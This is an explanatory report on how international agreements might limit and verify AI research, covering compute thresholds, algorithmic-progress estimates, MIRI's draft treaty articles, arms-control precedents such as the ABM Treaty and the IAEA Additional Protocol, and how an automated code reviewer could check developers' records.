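# Verifying limits on AI research by automated review of code and experiments

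## Why an agreement might limit AI research, and what would have to be checked

Several researchers and organisations have proposed international agreements that would slow or halt the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). These proposals usually start with limits on computing power, because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies can make them. Some would also limit research into better ways to build AI systems. An agreement might, for example, ban a particular training method or ban automated AI research, in which AI systems rather than people choose, write, run or interpret the experiments. Inspectors would then need a way to tell whether developers were complying. One suggestion is an AI reviewer, an AI system that reads a developer's code and records and reports possible breaches. No such reviewer appears to be in use.

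Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text with both kinds of limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It measures training runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some research would become controlled research, which developers may do if they declare it and accept monitoring. Other research would become prohibited research, which nobody may do. (Some writers call this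 second category "restricted" or "banned".)

### Three inputs, and what happens to a cap on one of them

In making the case for research limits, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains that AI progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power is the number of operations a developer spends on training. Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the model, the rule that adjusts it during training, and the sequence of training stages. Data is the text, code and practice tasks the model learns from. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Better data has much the same effect, and a cap on computing power does not prevent either from improving.

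Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at a cap of C can reach a capability that would have required C × g^t of computing power when the cap began.

MIRI's draft cites a 2024 paper by Ho and others on this point. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that paper's estimate as a factor of about 3 a year in the training compute needed for the same capability, based on data from 2012 to 2023 on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve after two years what would have taken 9 times as much compute at the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts many different tests of AI systems on one scale to compare models across years. Epoch AI's summary of the same title gives a higher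 estimate, about six times less training compute each year for the same capability. At that rate, the two-year factor is 36.

The MIRI post's own estimate is 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. This estimate also includes the later stages of training, and it measures "catch-up" progress, which is the fall in the compute a developer needs to match a capability that someone has already reached.

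| Yearly gain | Worth of a 10^24 FLOP run after two years | Time until it matches a 10^26 FLOP run that uses the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

Catch-up is arguably the right quantity for a cap, since the worry is that someone will reproduce a dangerous model with a training run the cap allows. But it probably overstates what researchers could do under a working halt, when there would be no leader ahead of them to copy. The figures in all four rows may also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a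 4-fold gain at 10^25. Gains that developers measured at the frontier may therefore shrink under a cap of 10^24. "Worth 36 times as much" refers to computing power and does not mean 36 times as capable.

Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that the erosion is large. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold in their frontier AI laws. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds Kaplan's judgement that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above that threshold, even if it put no limit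 on the speed of its own research. According to the same report, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from the later stages of training, though those stages use computing power too.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power. A reply noted that the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

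Tighter controls on chips would also slow algorithmic progress to some extent. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models investment in computing power as spilling over into algorithmic progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this model, if a government cut research compute to a tenth and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 35% of its old rate. If AI systems then multiplied research labour by ten, progress would rise to about 126% of the old rate. The exponents are one modelling choice among several, but the example shows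 why people who want a lasting halt worry about automated AI research in particular. A cap on single training runs would be weaker than a cut in research compute, because it would not limit the number of small experiments.

### Whether to limit research at all

MIRI argues that a halt would fail without limits on research. The draft agreement allows its technical body to revise the thresholds, so the body could keep lowering the cap as methods improve, but this would soon mean policing ordinary academic work. If methods became 6 times more efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about two and a half years to offset the gain. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes roughly 18 days on 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university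 lab.

Scher and colleagues write that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", and they acknowledge drawbacks to their own proposed ban on research. They say it would prevent some beneficial uses of AI, sacrifice the American lead, create some risk of leaked secrets and authoritarian abuse, and cause losses for industry and financial markets. Scher adds that officials could misuse the verification system for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues still support a ban because they argue that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

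In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yet Amodei also wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human in the loop. The law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily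 adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety and security work.

Some critics think this is far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers only to slow down slightly.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether developers can learn to control such systems while they build them. If they can, a ban would sacrifice medical advances and economic growth for little benefit. Otherwise, those gains would never arrive, even without a ban. The disagreement also depends on compliance, because a ban that only cautious countries obey would let the others take the lead. MIRI accepts this, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They conclude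 that the agreement must be global and that the parties must be able to check on one another. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports a slowdown of months, but not the halt of decades that MIRI has in mind, which would depend on verification.

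A third group would ration research instead of banning topics. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power and then shift it away from capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing power.

These proposals call for different checks. A ban is the hardest to review, because inspectors have to establish that nobody at the company is working on a prohibited subject, and one small experiment can be a breach. A waiting period requires them to establish when a particular model first helped with capabilities research, and whether work labelled "safety" deserved the label. A ration requires them to add up chip-hours by purpose, and small mistakes make little difference to the total. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities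 activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that a definition for rationing can neglect activities that use little computing power. All three proposals require a reviewer to judge what a piece of AI research was for.

### What an experiment leaves behind

Scher observes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. A small invented experiment shows what the trail looks like at a modern AI company.

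A researcher suspects that a change to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers after each batch of text, would let a model learn from fewer batches. She writes a one-page design document with the hypothesis and a plan, and two colleagues comment on it. She edits about forty lines in the company's code repository, which records every change with its author, time and identifier. She then asks the company's scheduling software for eight H100s and submits two one-day jobs, one with the old optimiser and one with the new. The job log records her name, the chips and 384 chip-hours. During the runs, an experiment tracker, which logs each training run or test, stores the settings, the code version, the hardware and the model's loss as it falls. With the new optimiser, the model reaches the old run's final loss after four-fifths of the training. She adds the chart to the design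 document, repeats the test on a larger model, and merges the change into the main training code.

Each of those first two runs used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval. The gain was a factor of 1.25. Five gains of that size multiply to about 3, and eight multiply to about 6, so a year's algorithmic progress could in principle consist of a handful of results like this one, if they held up at scale and combined cleanly. (They often don't.)

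If an AI agent had done the work, there would also be a detailed transcript of its instructions, its written reasoning, and the commands it ran. A human researcher's thinking leaves no comparable record unless she writes it down. Companies already have reasons to track how much their agents do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives public figures on the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

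The records differ in what they reveal. The design document states a purpose, which its author could disguise. The repository shows exactly what changed but may not show why, while the tracker shows whether the change made training more efficient. The job log has less detail, but it is harder to leave work out of it, because the chips were either busy or idle. Dean and Larsen's proposed version would list each job's type, user, chip model, chip-hours, AI model and data. One sample entry, for a research job of 96,000 chip-hours, names the training script and the dataset. An inspector who found a job that large with no matching entry in the tracker would have reason to ask about it.

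### Who might break the rules

Scher considers three kinds of violator, and a review of records works well for only one of them, established AI companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. These companies are highly capable, generally law-abiding and known to the authorities. Under an agreement they would become declared developers, meaning organisations that have identified themselves to the inspectors and accepted monitoring. They would hold the repositories, logs and transcripts that an AI reviewer needs, and Scher ranks automated code review among the best methods for monitoring them. They could still keep some work out of their records.

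A secret state project would hand over no records. It might have its own hidden data centres and professional security, and the inspectors might not know that it exists. Scher relies mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies in this case. Code review can help only if the project develops a new method on a small hidden cluster and then wants to train with it in a large monitored data centre, where a reviewer who read the training code could notice that the method was new.

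Scher expects the remaining group, lone academics and poorly funded researchers, to make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if they make any. Some would act from conviction and might publish their results, so ordinary monitoring of public research would be useful against them. A records review would catch them only if they rented monitored chips or worked for a declared developer. Criminal penalties would deter many researchers. Scher guesses that they would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

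Automating AI research weakens that deterrent. For now, a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, whom a government can watch and who may reveal the project. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most of the research, the project will need only the chips.

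## Where earlier arms agreements drew the line on research

Most arms control agreements limit objects that an inspector or a satellite can count, such as missiles and warships, and leave research alone. A few cover the work that comes before a weapon, and these are the closest precedents for a ban on AI research. Their negotiators had to choose the stage at which a ban or reporting requirement would begin, and their choice often depended on what the other side could observe.

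### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. They reasoned that if neither side could defend itself, neither would need more missiles to overcome the other's defences. Under Article V, each party agreed "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Both could still develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed test sites.

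The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not define "develop". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the parties understood the ban to start when a component moved from the laboratory to field testing, because neither could verify what the other did inside its laboratories. *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, a 1990 book that defends the treaty, says that under the American version of the rule, research became development when a prototype or "breadboard model" (a rough working assembly of the parts) left the laboratory ready for field tests. Any amount of laboratory work stayed legal. The treaty provided for no on-site inspections. Each side watched the other with satellites and radars and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites and radars. Each took its questions to a joint commission that met at least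 twice a year.

This arrangement caused little trouble until 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence, including weapons in space. Article II defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on a television talk show that the treaty allowed the development and testing of newer technologies such as lasers. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the equipment of 1972.

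Supporters of the new reading relied on Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) quotes its text, under which limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles" would be "subject to discussion". The supporters argued that the parties would not have planned to discuss such systems if creating them was illegal. Defenders of the older reading answered that the note concerned fixed land-based systems, which both sides could develop anyway. The negotiating record also supported the defenders. In September 1971 an American delegate asked his Soviet counterpart whether Article V covered "any type of present or future components", and the Soviet delegate agreed that it did. All but one of the senior American negotiators rejected the new reading.

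Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, wrote while that record was still secret. He thought the text favoured the stricter reading but left some doubt, which the drafters could easily have removed. The phrase "any current system" would have excluded lasers from the treaty, and a mention of "new physical principles" would have included them. The wording was loose partly because the United States, to protect a classified laser programme, forbade its negotiators to discuss which future technologies they had in mind. Soviet negotiators asked how the treaty could limit systems that nobody would specify. An agreement on AI research would face the same difficulty, because the training methods that most need a precise definition may be ones that companies have never published.

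In practice, Congress settled the matter in 1987 by refusing to fund tests that went beyond the strict reading, but the dispute still held up a treaty on nuclear missile cuts for nearly four years.

Engineers also learned to work around the line. SDI officials planned to fire a space laser called Zenith Star at accelerating rockets, and argued that this was not an ABM test because the rockets would be flying downward. They planned to test small interceptors designed for orbit by launching them from the ground without their main engines. The Pentagon also argued that Zenith Star turned too slowly to replace an interceptor missile, a claim that *The ABM Treaty and National Security* describes as essentially unverifiable without detailed on-site inspection. Brent Scowcroft, later President Bush's national security adviser, proposed the simpler standard of asking whether the United States would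 object if it saw the Soviets run the same test. The book finds no SDI experiment up to 1990 that clearly broke the treaty, and only one significant Soviet violation, a very large radar building at Krasnoyarsk.

The Soviet Union responded to SDI in 1985 by seeking a ban on research into "space-strike arms" as well as on their testing, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. CIA analysts reported in *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* that Soviet negotiators gave inconsistent accounts of which research they meant. The analysts thought this was partly because the negotiators were describing the American weapons process in terms taken from the Soviet one, which had different stages. The United States never accepted a ban on research, and in 2002 it withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build defences against smaller states.

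### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, draws the line by purpose rather than by stage of work. Under Article I, states may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The article does not list research among the banned activities.

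A test based on purpose can still apply as technology changes. It covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, whereas the ABM Treaty left room for dispute over lasers. But someone has to judge why a scientist did an experiment, which even biologists can disagree about, and the convention has no inspectors to do this. States can consult one another, raise concerns at review conferences, or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

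The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites, which worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. Defectors exposed the programme, including Vladimir Pasechnik, a former director of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) blames the failure on the lack of verification and a reliance on states to report on themselves.

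Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, which Wasil and colleagues attribute to concern about proprietary information. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also cites disputes over biodefence and export controls. AI companies would have at least as much to lose from inspections as drug companies did.

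### Nuclear research: the Additional Protocol and Section T

Before the 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly tracked nuclear material by counting uranium and plutonium at the sites a state had declared, and they had little right to look elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite the inspections. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force.

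Article 2 requires a state to describe and locate its "nuclear fuel cycle-related research and development activities not involving nuclear material". This covers any such research the government funds, authorises or controls, wherever it takes place. The state must also make every reasonable effort to report private research on the most sensitive processes, such as enriching uranium. The protocol's definition of fuel cycle research includes work on enrichment, reactors, fuel fabrication and reprocessing, but excludes basic science and medical and agricultural research.

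All of this research remains legal under the protocol, in a category close to what drafters of AI agreements call controlled research. The declarations are useful because IAEA analysts can compare them with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. If a laboratory appears in those sources but not in the state's declaration, the analysts have grounds to ask questions. The IAEA may then visit, usually at 24 hours' notice. The protocol forbids it to check every declaration "mechanistically or systematically", and the host state may protect commercial secrets during the visit.

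The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers went further and banned some research by name. Section T of its first annex lists four kinds of activity that could contribute to a nuclear explosive:

- designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices;
- work on systems that set off explosives at many points at once, of a type suitable for a bomb;
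- work on high-speed cameras and similar instruments suitable for studying such explosions;
- work on neutron sources driven by explosives.

The second and third items have industrial and scientific uses, so Iran could ask a joint commission to approve and monitor their use for non-nuclear purposes. The ban on simulations had no such exception, and it is probably the closest any arms agreement has come to a ban on running a particular kind of software.

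Unlike other sections of the deal, Section T did not itself require Iran to declare equipment, accept cameras or admit inspectors. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that the agency had limited tools for checking compliance with the section and asked the parties to clarify what they expected. Russia held that the agency had no authority over the section, while Western governments thought its general inspection rights were enough. The IAEA later listed Section T among the commitments it was monitoring, but it is hard to see how an inspector would find a simulation run on an ordinary office computer. In 2015 the agency had concluded that Iran modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete. It based that judgement largely on documents and intelligence from member states.

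Iran's earlier weapons research came to light in stages. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed secret nuclear facilities, and Wasil and colleagues describe how IAEA inspections then found Iran in breach of its obligations. Far more detail emerged in January 2018, when Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and stole the programme's archive, which contained thorough records that no inspector had seen. Israel said the archive held 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on compact discs. Iran called the documents fakes. Most of them described work done before the end of 2003, so they did not show a breach of Section T, but they did show how much Iran had left out of its account of past work.

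The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025.

### Distinguishability

To explain why states could accept inspectors in nuclear plants but not in pharmaceutical ones, Daley draws on the work of two political scientists, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They call a technology distinguishable if an outsider can easily tell whether a state is using it for military or civilian purposes. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions follow different paths of development, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

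Intrusive inspections can expose secrets unrelated to what the inspectors came to check. The risk depends on the second property Vaynman and Volpe describe, integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A visitor to a uranium enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or its software industry. Daley notes that a fermenter, by contrast, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

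| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements, at first without inspections | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with no inspections or tightly limited ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements, and none with effective verification |

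A technology can move between these categories. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore asked for extensive on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles stood in hardened silos while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Once a spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, it could also dock to sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

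Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category for arms control, because any sign of a system's purpose would lie deep in its source code, which states would not want to reveal. Research code looks at least as difficult by their criteria. Forty lines of code that improve an optimiser look much the same whether they are meant for a medical model or a prohibited one. Researchers test both kinds of model on the same chips, and they can turn a permitted run into a prohibited one by editing a settings file.

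There are some reasons to be cautious about this prediction. Only five of the 24 technologies in the study fall in the worst box, and the study leaves out enabling technologies, which arguably include AI. The study also distinguishes military from civilian use, whereas an AI agreement would distinguish prohibited research from other research, and much of the research in both categories would be civilian. Its drafters would have some freedom to draw the line where the code or experiments differ visibly. Daley is somewhat more hopeful about computing power, since a large training cluster is a physical installation that uses electricity and depends on a concentrated supply chain.

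Daley also describes a feedback loop relevant to AI reviewers. Better analysis helps a monitor detect violations, but it also helps it infer secrets from the same data. The inspected state responds by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and the other side then demands more access. A more capable reviewer could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, unless the inspected side can check what the reviewer passes on.

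### Who did the inspecting

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, used a database from Uppsala University to count 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty did the work in 26%, and an existing outside body did it in 21%. The count covers what the treaties provided for, not whether the inspections worked. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same 99 mechanisms but put the number of treaties at 33.

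If the United States and China made an agreement on their own, precedent suggests that each country's inspectors would examine the other's developers. Mutual inspection was tolerable for missiles because inspectors could do their job without reading design drawings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the thirty Americans who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. A reviewer of AI code would read something much closer to the drawings, which strengthens the case for a neutral body or for a machine that reports only possible breaches. Treaties also tended to give politically awkward work to institutions. Of the 13 mechanisms for checking a challenge to a state's compliance, 9 assigned the task to an institutional body.

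### What changes when the evidence is software

Code takes far less work to inspect than nuclear facilities do. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. An inspector with a copy of a code repository could search every change by date, author or content within minutes, and an AI reviewer could read all of them. AI review might also ease a staffing problem raised by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. They also warn that inspection rules would need constant revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely hold.

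Easy copying also helps a violator. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed whole classes of missile while each other's inspectors watched. Inspectors can't confirm that every copy of a training method is gone, because someone may have kept it on a memory stick or a researcher may remember it.

Deleted code also leaves no physical trace like the uranium particles that cling to soil and walls for years. In 2020 IAEA inspectors took samples at two undeclared Iranian sites where they suspected nuclear work before 2004, and laboratories found uranium in the samples. The chips that ran a deleted program drew power and gave off heat, but a permitted program would have done the same. If the company's own logs and backups are gone, an inspector may have only stolen documents and people willing to talk, the kinds of evidence that exposed the Soviet and Iranian programmes.

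The ABM Treaty's negotiators left laboratory research unrestricted because nobody could see into the laboratories. AI developers already record much of their laboratory work, and if they opened those records to inspectors, an agreement could start its ban much earlier, at the first small experiment. But the ban would then depend on continued access, which the ABM Treaty did not need because test ranges are hard to hide from satellites. If a government revoked the reviewers' logins, which it could do in a moment, the other parties could only watch data centres from outside.

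## Writing a prohibition that can be checked

An inspector can check a rule only against things that developers record. If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, the inspector can look up the chip-hours, but two honest inspectors could read the same file and disagree about whether it shows work "toward superintelligence". The wording of a ban therefore determines much of what an AI reviewer could do.

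### What a rule can refer to

Drafters have at least seven options, which they can combine.

| The rule refers to | Example | What a reviewer needs | Do code and logs contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No research meant to make general-purpose AI more capable | The reason for each experiment | Partly. Design documents give reasons, but code rarely does |
| Effect on capability | No change that cuts training compute by more than 10% | Paired runs, with and without the change | Yes, if the developer ran both |
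| A named method or architecture | No training spread across several data centres | Training code and settings | Yes |
| Who does the work | No AI system may choose which experiments to run | Who made each decision | Partly. AI agents leave transcripts, but people mostly don't |
| Computing power | No experiment above 10^21 FLOP | Number of chips, hours, and how hard the chips worked | Yes |
| An allowlist | Only approved training methods | Training code, settings and the list | Yes, apart from changes in the data |
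| A waiting period | No use of a new model in AI research for 90 days | The date training ended, and a log of later uses | The dates, yes. The purpose of each use, only partly |

The invented experiment from the first section shows how differently these rules would work. In it, a researcher tested a new optimiser on eight H100s and found that it cut the training needed by a fifth.

Enforcing a rule about the purpose of research depends on what people write down. The hypothesis in a researcher's design document might be enough to show a violation, but after a ban she could keep the same code and write instead that she hoped to make a medical model cheaper. Her managers could also move the work to a team with "safety" in its name. AI agents leave better evidence of purpose because somebody has to give them instructions, though those instructions can also contain a cover story.

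If the rule concerns effect, her stated reasons don't matter. The experiment tracker holds both runs, and a 20% saving would break a 10% limit. But she learned the size of the saving only by running the test. Such a rule can forbid her to use or share the result, but she can't know in advance whether the first test is legal. The rule also gives developers a reason to skip the run with the old optimiser, since reviewers would then have nothing to compare. And a small test can understate a gain that grows with scale, as in Davidson's example.

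An AI reviewer would probably be best at checking bans on named methods, because the method appears in the code. But programmers can usually write the same calculation in another way. For example, an agreement might ban "mixture of experts" designs, in which a model sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks. A developer could describe the same model as one very large layer, most of which the program skips for any given word. A reviewer that looked for the usual function names would miss it, and a lawyer could argue that the ban did not apply. A list of banned methods would also omit new ones, such as the researcher's optimiser.

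A ban on automated AI research is hard to check because it depends on who made each decision, and an employee can submit an AI system's proposal under her own name. The share of research done by AI is also hard to measure.

A limit on computing power can be checked with the most reliable evidence, but almost any such limit would allow the optimiser test. A developer could also split a long run into jobs that each start from the model the previous job saved. A hundred jobs of 10^22 FLOP add up to a run of 10^24. MIRI's draft applies its limits to total training FLOP, so a reviewer would have to trace where every job started and add up the FLOP used across the chain.

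An allowlist names the training methods that developers may use, and everything else needs permission. The reviewer reports any difference between the code and the list, and does not have to work out what the difference is for or how much it helps. Scher and colleagues suggest an allowlist for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would check these runs for new methods, which would be "evidence that restricted research had taken place". The optimiser test is far too small to be checked, but inspectors would find the new optimiser once the company used it in a run large enough to be checked.

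A strict allowlist would produce constant requests for approval, because engineers change training code every day to fix faults or suit new chips. A looser one would let real improvements through. A developer could also leave the approved code alone and improve the data instead. A list detailed enough to check code against might itself be dangerous, because it would describe the best training methods of several companies, and the inspectors would have to keep it from the companies' rivals.

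### Articles VIII and IX of MIRI's draft

MIRI's research ban exists in two versions. The broader one is *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The article covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It also covers decentralised training, training methods for consumer hardware, every approach to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips and ways to make them.

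The prohibition in MIRI's November 2025 report restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification". A better training method is restricted if it would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. Decentralised training is restricted if it would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored sites, or if its purpose is to evade the limits on computing power. The report exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, as long as it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities".

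The narrower version would allow much more useful work but would be harder for a reviewer to apply. If the optimiser experiment took place at a frontier developer, the website's version would cover it as soon as the records showed more efficient training. Under the report's version, the reviewer would have to decide whether a 1.25-fold gain is dramatic, and most people would probably say it isn't.

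That would be an odd result, given MIRI's reasons for limiting research. Scher and colleagues fear the steady "grind" of algorithmic progress, sudden jumps, and new approaches to AI that might need far fewer chips. Their example of a jump is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. The word "dramatically" covers the transformer but probably not the grind, which consists largely of gains like a factor of 1.25. In their commentary on the article, Scher and colleagues extend the ban to any work that could make training more efficient, which is close to the website's version. A reviewer using the article and a reviewer using the commentary could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same forty lines of code.

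The exemption for "scientific discovery" is also broader than it sounds. AI research is a science too, and a model that can plan chemistry experiments has probably learned to reason and write code in general. A developer could train such a model under the exemption and keep what they learned about training. The condition about general cognitive capabilities should prevent this, but it requires the reviewer to judge how general the model is, so the exemption saves no work.

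#### Who decides what is prohibited

Both versions use "Restricted Research" for everything the article covers. A Research Controls division sorts this research into controlled research, which member states must monitor and open to the division for review, and prohibited research, which the draft calls "Banned". Neither version of the article classifies its examples this way. A better chip design could fall into either class, so until the division decided, a reviewer could tell that the work came under the article but not whether it was a breach.

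Each member state sends a representative to the division. The division may interpret the categories, redefine them, and move the boundary between controlled and prohibited research. It can do this when conditions change or when a researcher, an organisation or a member state asks. Changes must follow a procedure that the draft sets out for the agreement's technical body. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, oversees the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster.

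Rules need to be revised quickly when methods change every few months, but quick revisions make the rules less predictable. Research that is controlled in March might be prohibited by June. An AI reviewer would have to judge each job by the rules in force on the day the job ran, and developers would need dated copies of every revision.

Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made data about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe. This resembles an allowlist more than a list of bans, since everything in the field began as secret and officials released it piece by piece. American courts have never settled whether the arrangement is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article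 about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

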